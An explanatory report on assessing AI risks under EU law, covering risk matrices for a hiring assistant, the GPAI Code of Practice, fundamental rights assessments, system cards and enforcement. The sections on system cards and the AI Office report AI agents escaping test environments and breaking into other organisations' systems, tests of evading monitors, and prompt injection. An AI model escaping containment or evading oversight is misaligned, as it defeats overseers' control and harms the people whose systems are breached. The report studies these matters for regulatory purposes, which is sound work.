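Suppose an EU agency receives 1,000 job applications a year and buys an assistant built on a general-purpose model. The assistant summarises each CV, ranks the applicants and drafts the rejection letters, and a recruiter reviews all of it. Before scoring any risks, the agency has to define the levels it will use.

An assessor might rate the likelihood of a failure as "unlikely" if they expect fewer than one case in ten years, "low" if they expect less than one a year, "high" for one to ten a year, and "very high" for more than ten a year. For severity, "limited" could mean harm that can be fixed with some effort, "significant" could mean serious harm that is hard to reverse, and "very significant" could mean a danger to life or something equally grave.

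Three failures then go into the register:

- **A discriminatory ranking.** The assistant puts applicants below the cut-off because their names suggest a foreign origin. The sources may be the training data or the instructions, and the consequence is a lost chance of a job, which the agency rates as significant.
- **A leak.** A rejection letter mentions another applicant's illness, because the assistant can open every file. This is also significant, since nobody can make the reader forget it.
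- **An invented qualification.** The summary credits an applicant with a diploma she does not have. The mistake will probably come out at the interview, so the agency rates it as limited, although another applicant may have missed an interview because of it.

The agency can estimate how often each failure happens by running a paired-input audit with its own job advertisements, checking a batch of test letters, and comparing summaries with the original CVs. The figures below are invented and show how many cases remain each year if a recruiter catches 90% of the errors and if a recruiter catches 10%.

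| | Discriminatory ranking | Leaked illness | Invented diploma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPS heading | Fairness | Security | Accuracy |
| Severity | Significant | Significant | Limited |
| Errors by the assistant | 4 a year | 0.5 a year | 8 a year |
| After careful review | 0.4, low likelihood | 0.05, unlikely | 0.8, low likelihood |
| Risk with careful review | High | Medium | Medium |
| After weak review | 3.6, high likelihood | 0.45, low likelihood | 7.2, high likelihood |
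| Risk with weak review | Very high | High | High |

Weak oversight raises all three ratings by one level, although the guidance has no separate heading for it. The EDPS mentions human review as a measure against inaccurate output, and writes that it "ensures that the model's predictions are double-checked". The experiments with overseers give little reason for such confidence, and a recruiter who caught 90% of biased rankings would be exceptional. The listed risk closest to an oversight risk is interpretation bias, as when a doctor treats a score of 0.8 as a definite diagnosis.

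Adding "weak oversight" to the register as a fourth risk would count the same rejected applicants, leaked illnesses and invented diplomas twice. But if it is left out, an assessor who rates each heading separately may assume each time that the recruiter's review works. All three ratings also depend on the same recruiter, so they will rise together if that person is overworked.

The number of applications matters about as much as oversight. If the agency received 10,000 applications instead of 1,000, ten times as many cases would remain after a careful recruiter's review, and the three ratings would again rise by one level, even though the assistant would be no worse.

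The choice of severity level can outweigh all these estimates. If the leaked detail is the address of someone hiding from a violent former partner, the severity becomes very significant and the risk very high, whether the recruiter catches 90% of such letters or 10%. The matrix is therefore least informative about oversight when the potential harm is most severe, which is when oversight matters most.

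### From a rating to a remedy

Suppose the agency has decided in advance to accept no risk above medium. Even with careful review, it has to do something about the ranking. The EDPS lists four options: avoid, mitigate, transfer or accept the risk. Transfer suits financial losses better than violations of rights. A contract that makes the vendor pay damages protects the agency's budget, but the applicant has still lost the job.

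Knowing the source of each risk helps the agency choose a remedy. It could avoid the ranking risk by switching that function off and keeping the summaries. It could address the leak by letting the assistant open only one applicant's file at a time, which doesn't depend on the recruiter's attention. For the diploma, it could make the assistant quote the line of the CV that supports each claimed qualification, so that the recruiter can check it.

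A remedy can address the right principle and still not suit the case. The EDPS's suggestions for preventing the disclosure of personal data include software that stops a model from reproducing its training data exactly. According to the title of the paper it cites for this, such filters give "a False Sense of Privacy". In the agency's case, the filter would not help because the illness was in an open file and never in the training data.

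After treating the risks, the agency estimates them again. If it cannot reduce them by reasonable means, the EDPS expects it to look for a different solution and to consult the EDPS first.

### What the model's provider assesses

The company that made the underlying model assesses something else, namely what the model could do to society at large, wherever anyone uses it. Providers that have signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) follow four steps that resemble those of ISO 31000:

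1. They identify systemic risks, using the Code's list of risks and sources, and write scenarios for each.
2. They analyse each risk. They collect information from sources such as incident databases and experts, test the model, work out how the harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity.
3. They decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The decision has to include a safety margin for flawed tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail.
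4. If the risk is not acceptable, they add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model, and begin again at step 1.

A provider must complete these steps before it puts the model on the market, and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It sets its own criteria, as the EU agency does, but unlike the agency it must justify them in a report to the AI Office and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It generally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

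The agency's ratings depend on how often something goes wrong, while the Code's risk tiers depend mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must describe abilities the model does not yet have. For cyberattacks, the tiers might run from finding known weaknesses to breaking into a well-defended network without help. A provider can test for such abilities before there are any attacks to count. But the Code lets providers express their estimates as a single word such as "moderate", a matrix or a probability distribution, so two providers' results may be impossible to compare.

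The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
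| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Until an incident is resolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. A provider has longer to report a death than a power failure, probably because a disruption or a breach can spread while the authorities wait. The order of the deadlines therefore does not reliably show how serious the harms are.

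The last row includes risks that are not on the Code's compulsory list. If the model behind a hiring tool led to rankings that broke EU equality law, its provider might have to report this within 15 days, even if it had concluded that discrimination was not a systemic risk of its model. The deadline runs from the day the provider learns of the model's involvement or has good reason to suspect it, so a provider that never hears from the employers who use its model will not report the problem and will not have missed the deadline.

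### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current text. The duty applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to assess and price their life or health insurance. A public hospital that screens nurses' CVs with AI would have to make the assessment, but a supermarket chain with the same software would not.

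The assessment has six parts:

- the processes in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- the human oversight measures
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

This list starts from the people affected, whereas the EDPS starts from legal principles. It includes human oversight as a separate item, and its question about frequency establishes how much the system will be used, which is necessary for any estimate of likelihood. However, Article 27 requires only a description of the oversight. The hospital could truthfully write that a recruiter reviews every ranking without knowing whether that recruiter catches 90% of the errors or 10%. The article also does not prescribe a matrix or any other method for rating the risks.

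The deployer must send its results to the market surveillance authority on a template that the AI Office must supply. No final version exists yet, but the European Commission has drafted a questionnaire and is collecting comments on it (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out elements for a model template. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Catalan data protection authority has released free software that places each affected right on one of four risk levels. These tools can help a deployer prepare, but completing one will not replace completing the official form.

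The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 kept the assessment but made two changes to it. First, the European Parliament and Council postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The other change concerns the overlap with data protection impact assessments, which the GDPR already requires for risky uses of personal data. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* still shows the earlier wording, under which the new assessment "shall complement" the data protection assessment. A deployer may now refer to or copy the relevant sections of its data protection assessment where these already meet a requirement of Article 27, and the official template must allow for this.

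*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns that this could become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection risks. The legal text does not allow deployers to do that, since a cross-reference counts only for requirements that the older document already meets. The danger remains in practice, because a hospital's data protection assessment may explain at length who can read the CVs and how long the hospital keeps them, but never mention how a rejected nurse can challenge the ranking.

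A joint document can avoid this fault. The 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network for data protection officers, has separate questions to determine whether the deployer needs each kind of assessment.

### The Council of Europe's method and China's framework

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted its HUDERIA method in November 2024. It is voluntary and covers an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The method has four parts: an analysis of the system's context, which also helps decide whether a full assessment is worthwhile; consultation with the people affected; an assessment of risks and impacts; and a plan to mitigate them.

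HUDERIA considers probability and splits severity into how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be reversed. For the CV assistant, this would separate the leak about an illness, which affects one person and cannot be reversed, from the ranking, which may affect many people but which the agency can partly correct by reopening the competition. The EDPS matrix has a single severity scale, and the agency rated both harms as significant on it. The consultation could also add harms to the register, because rejected applicants may know of some that the recruiters have not noticed.

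China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, sorts risks by source. It distinguishes risks inherent in the technology, risks from applying it, and wider social effects of its use, and it links risks to countermeasures. This makes it practical for engineers, who can go straight from a faulty dataset to a remedy. Its weakness is the reverse of the EDPS's, because discrimination can appear both as a flaw in a model and as an effect on society. Anyone who wants to know how well applicants are protected has to look in more than one place.

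The framework is guidance. Binding duties come from other Chinese rules, such as the 2023 measures on generative AI. Irigoyen and colleagues report that, under these measures, services capable of influencing public opinion must undergo a security evaluation.

### Whether anyone should score rights at all

A rating of "medium" for discrimination seems to imply that some discrimination is acceptable. The objection to such ratings is that each person has a right not to be discriminated against, and a low average rate of discrimination does not satisfy that right. Suppose the assistant saves the agency 500 hours of work a year but causes four people to miss out on an interview because of their names. The saved hours do nothing for those four, who never agreed to the exchange. Giving the benefit and the harm numerical scores would wrongly suggest that they are comparable.

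Weighing rights is legitimate in itself, since EU law permits limits on most rights if the limits are necessary and proportionate. When the European Parliament and Council banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, they acknowledged that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and justified it as closely tailored to its purpose. They did this without scores. Testing necessity also requires checking whether a milder measure would achieve the same aim, and a matrix doesn't include that check. If summaries without a ranking would save the agency nearly as much time, the ranking is hard to defend however the risk is rated.

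Risk ratings set priorities but do not grant permission. An institution with 15 risks and two engineers can use them to decide which risks to address first. The EDPS states that its framework does not replace a legal compliance check, so an unlawful ranking by the system remains unlawful even if the matrix rates the risk as medium.

The design of the method can also limit the damage. Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026) is a note advising EU-funded researchers, not official EU guidance. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for such researchers that uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, with no numerical scores and no averaging across rights. The ban on averaging matters most, because if three rights stood at level 1 and a fourth at level 4, the average of 1.75 would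 hide the level 4 risk.

Canada goes further towards a single result. Irigoyen and colleagues report that its federal officials must answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation before they automate a decision about people, and that the answers place the whole system on one of four levels. The level determines which safeguards apply, so officials cannot accept a high result and carry on without them. Because the whole system gets one level, the result does not show which right is in danger.

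An agency that refuses to rate the risks still faces the trade-off. If it rejects the assistant, it goes back to recruiters who read 1,000 CVs by themselves and who may also discriminate. To choose responsibly, it needs to compare the two options, using at least a rough estimate of how many people each would harm.

The objection is strongest at the evaluation step. The EDPS, following ISO 31000, says an organisation decides whether to accept a risk according to its "risk appetite" and goals. That is reasonable when a company risks its own money, but in hiring the agency would be deciding how much risk the applicants bear. An assessor can answer this part of the objection by treating the legal minimum as a fixed limit and applying the organisation's own criteria only to the risk that remains once that limit is met.

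Ratings without numbers still depend on judgement. Irigoyen and colleagues find that current approaches often lack thorough empirical validation across organisations. A simple test would be to have two teams assess the same hiring tool independently and compare their registers. If one team rated the lost interview as limited and the other as very significant, that disagreement would matter more than the audit's measurements.

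## Published assessments and enforcement cases

Companies and regulators have also applied these categories to real products, and some of their work is public. Developers publish safety reports with new models, organisations have told an EU agency how they assess high-risk AI, and authorities in Rome and Brussels have acted against model providers.

These documents are case reports. Each can show that a company ran a certain test or that an authority used a certain law, but not how often this happens. There are few of them, and companies choose what goes into their own reports. The public usually doesn't learn about risk assessments that companies keep internal or complaints that authorities drop.

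### Safety reports from Anthropic and OpenAI

With each major model, both companies publish a "system card", a long report on what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. The latest are Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), all from November 2026. The table also draws on cards from earlier in the year, including OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The last column concerns the companies' own safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

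| Principle | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests | Linked to a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Escapes from test environments, ability to evade monitoring | Obeying restrictions, evading monitors | Partly, through misalignment and autonomy |
| Robustness | Prompt injection, honesty | Attempts to bypass safety rules, prompt injection, hallucinations in cases that users flagged | Only where a safeguard protects against weapons or cyberattacks |
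| Privacy | No chapter among the first six | No chapter among the first ten | No |
| Non-discrimination | The BBQ benchmark | A fairness test, in the card for GPT-5.6 | No |

OpenAI's cards give different risks very different amounts of space. The GPT-6 Astra card has about 50 pages on alignment and monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing), four on deliberate attacks and about one on hallucinations. In the earlier GPT-5.6 card, the chapter on bias fits on a single page. Page counts are a poor measure of how much testing a company did, since an established test needs less explanation than a new one. But they show which results the company thought it had to explain.

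Human oversight gets the most space, but the 50 pages cover only whether the model evades or resists the people in charge, which is close to the Code's category of loss of control. None of the headings in those two chapters mentions a test of whether users notice the model's mistakes, although most of the experiments with overseers found that people were weak at this.

Assessments may test privacy indirectly. For example, a prompt injection test can show that an agent hands over someone's data, but not whether the model has memorised a home address.

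### Which results affect a release

OpenAI's framework tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for the other two.

A model rated Critical can still be released. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach that rating. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions and isolated such models more strictly inside the company.

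Anthropic addresses the same dangers by restricting access. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

Outside testing also led OpenAI to change a model before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that the biosecurity organisation got access on 26 October and found that an early variant, with the surrounding filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the change added a second layer of protection.

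Bias and privacy have no such thresholds. Anthropic reports its bias tests in a chapter on safeguards and harmlessness, separate from the risks covered by its scaling policy, which contains the thresholds. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored close to zero for bias on the BBQ benchmark, so nobody had to decide whether a bad score should delay the release.

A poor result outside the thresholds can still lead to a fix. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 fell short in some areas of child safety. It had largely dealt with the problems by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions) of its own chatbot, and planned to address them in training later. A firm that builds its own product on the model writes its own system prompt, so it would probably not benefit from the prompt change.

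Even the Code's four specified risks do not all get the same treatment. OpenAI does not include harmful manipulation among its tracked categories, although Anthropic tests whether its models will help with malicious influence campaigns.

The thresholds leave a lot to judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November card, complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". In one biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what number would have been high enough.

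Mowshowitz also rejects Anthropic's decision that the model stays below an autonomy threshold. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. A threshold guarantees that the company will examine a risk and state a conclusion, a guarantee that bias and privacy lack, but the company still interprets its own results.

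The reports that the Code of Practice requires are separate from system cards and go to the AI Office. A provider may assess discrimination in those reports without publishing the result.

### What makers and users of high-risk AI consider

Much less is public about how organisations assess hiring tools and other high-risk systems, so the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) asked them. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is based on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts between summer 2024 and early 2025. The interviews covered systems used for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. FRA also spoke to 18 members of the public.

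None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also looked for bias. Awareness of discrimination had grown since a similar FRA study in 2020, but it did not always lead to action. One employer measured gender and age bias in its system but did not change its processes. One provider said it had not developed internal guidelines because too few customers asked about fundamental rights.

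Interviewees often overlooked the right most closely connected with their own field:

| Field | Rights that no provider or deployer mentioned |
|---|---|
| Education | Education |
| Employment | Choosing an occupation and engaging in work |
| Law enforcement | Presumption of innocence, right of defence |
| Public benefits | Social security and social assistance |

The makers of a dialect recognition system, used to help establish where asylum applicants come from, saw no risk to the right to asylum. An expert pointed out that if the system gets the dialect wrong, officials will presume that the applicant is lying.

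The four principles would not have filled these gaps. For example, software may underrate the reading ability of children who speak another language at home, a problem that one deployer raised with FRA. An assessor could record this under robustness, because the result is wrong, and under non-discrimination, because it affects one group more. Neither label would prompt the assessor to consider that a school might place the child in a lower class because of the result. One organisation that FRA interviewed uses a questionnaire on 50 fundamental rights. It first establishes what the system does and where, so that it can exclude the rights that are not relevant.

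Organisations probably handled privacy best because they already had a procedure for it, the data protection impact assessment. This is some evidence that legal duties influence what assessors look for. If so, the new fundamental rights impact assessment could lead them to consider more rights, provided that the official template names rights beyond privacy and equality. FRA recommends that the accompanying guidance name such rights too.

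Interviewees mentioned human oversight mainly as a way to reduce other risks. They relied on it heavily, but FRA warns that it cannot be the only safeguard.

Interviewees also disagreed about which systems are high-risk, and people describing the same system sometimes classified it differently. The AI Act exempts some systems in sensitive fields if they only perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and providers decide for themselves whether this applies. A provider that wrongly claims the exemption does not have to carry out the assessments that might reveal the mistake.

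FRA chose the countries and fields for variety, so its 38 interviews cannot show what share of European organisations neglect a given right. The duties did not yet apply, and many interviewees were waiting for guidance. Some recognised a risk only when the interviewer raised it, so those who did not mention a right may not have thought of it. FRA also exists to promote fundamental rights and is helping the AI Office to write the template, which gives it a reason to stress the need for guidance. But these limitations are unlikely to account for its main finding, because interviewees had little reason to hide a thorough rights assessment.

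### Italy's fine on OpenAI

The best-known penalty against a chatbot provider was imposed under data protection law. On 20 March 2023, a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned the service and opened an investigation. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a public awareness campaign.

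ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the Garante fined OpenAI partly because it found that the company had used personal data to train ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and had not told people enough about this. The Garante also accused OpenAI of failing to notify it of the data breach.

All three are privacy violations, but they have different sources. The lack of a legal basis concerns the training data, the lack of information concerns how OpenAI released its product, and the missing notification followed a fault in the chat service. None of the charges required proof that the model had memorised anyone's data, so none needed the extraction experiments, which provide most of the measurements on privacy.

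The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it, including the fine and the campaign, on 18 March 2026. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court ruled on jurisdiction alone and never examined the alleged violations. In cross-border cases, the GDPR normally gives the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment. According to PPC Land, OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time of the breach but opened one in Ireland before the Garante reached its decision.

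Accounts of the ruling differ, partly because of when and for whom they were written. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the judgment, said that the court had overturned the substance of the decision. The court's full reasoning, published on 28 May, does not support this. WSGR's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) presents the ruling as a success for the law firm's client.

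The case therefore does not establish whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully, but it shows a limit of classifying risks by principle. Classifying the risk under privacy correctly led to a data protection authority, but that authority did not have the power to decide.

### The AI Office's first requests

Only the Commission enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, so national authorities cannot get into the same dispute over them. The duties have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with yearly sales of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, forty times the Italian fine.

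The AI Office first used these powers to request information from providers of the most advanced models, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Agents from both companies had escaped from test environments that summer and broken into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which in March 2025 had described loss of control as close to science fiction. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

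As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open them in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. The expected date and the reasons for an investigation come from unnamed sources, and the Commission could still decide against one.

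When the Code was published, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, had said that the credibility of Europe's framework depended on "real consequences for non-compliance". Andrews quotes him in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and also reports the complaint of several members of Parliament that late changes had weakened the Code's risk assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far faced no such consequences under the AI Act, though four months is a short time for an investigation of this kind.

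### Whether the Act covers models under test

Both escapes happened during testing, which creates a legal difficulty. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. Several lawyers therefore doubt that the Commission can act. They read the Act as applying the duties only to models that a company has placed on the market.

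The Commission's side can cite Article 55, which obliges providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release or use. Including "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission may treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

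Much may depend on whether the company later released the model that escaped. If it did, the escape was part of the development of a product on the EU market, and Article 55 fits well. If it did not, it is harder to argue that the exemption does not apply. Article 2 withdraws the exemption from testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to mean a planned trial, and these agents were supposed to stay inside a closed environment.

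The exemption is reasonable because researchers need to study dangerous behaviour without first meeting the requirements for a finished product, and the laws against computer intrusion apply to laboratories anyway. But the lawyers' reading would leave a large gap. Loss of control, one of the Code's four specified risks, can occur before release, as it did here. Under that reading, the Commission could not ask whether a company had been able to contain a model until the company sold it.

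### Principles that have led to action

The enforcement record is uneven across the four principles.

| Principle | Action | Law | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Requests about containing and monitoring models | AI Act | Commission assessing the replies |
| Robustness | The same requests, as far as they concern security | AI Act | Commission assessing the replies |
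| Privacy | Fine on OpenAI | GDPR | Annulled for lack of jurisdiction |
| Non-discrimination | None in these cases | Equal-treatment law, later also the AI Act's high-risk rules | n/a |

In the entries for human oversight and robustness, the Commission has asked only whether a company can contain its agents. It has not asked whether a recruiter corrects a biased ranking or how often a chatbot invents facts. The duties under Articles 14 and 15 that cover those failures in high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

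The postponement also helps to explain why discrimination is missing. Until the high-risk rules apply, a rejected applicant depends mainly on equal-treatment law, national courts and equality bodies. These work best when the victim knows about the unfair treatment, which is rare in hiring. By contrast, the companies disclosed the summer's break-ins, and the affected ChatGPT users in 2023 could see other people's conversation titles.

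Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can use Article 77 of the AI Act to obtain documents that the Act requires companies to keep, and can sometimes request technical tests of a high-risk system. This could uncover discrimination that no applicant can see. But FRA warns that such bodies may lack the money and staff for the work, and they will find little in the documents if a company never looked for bias.
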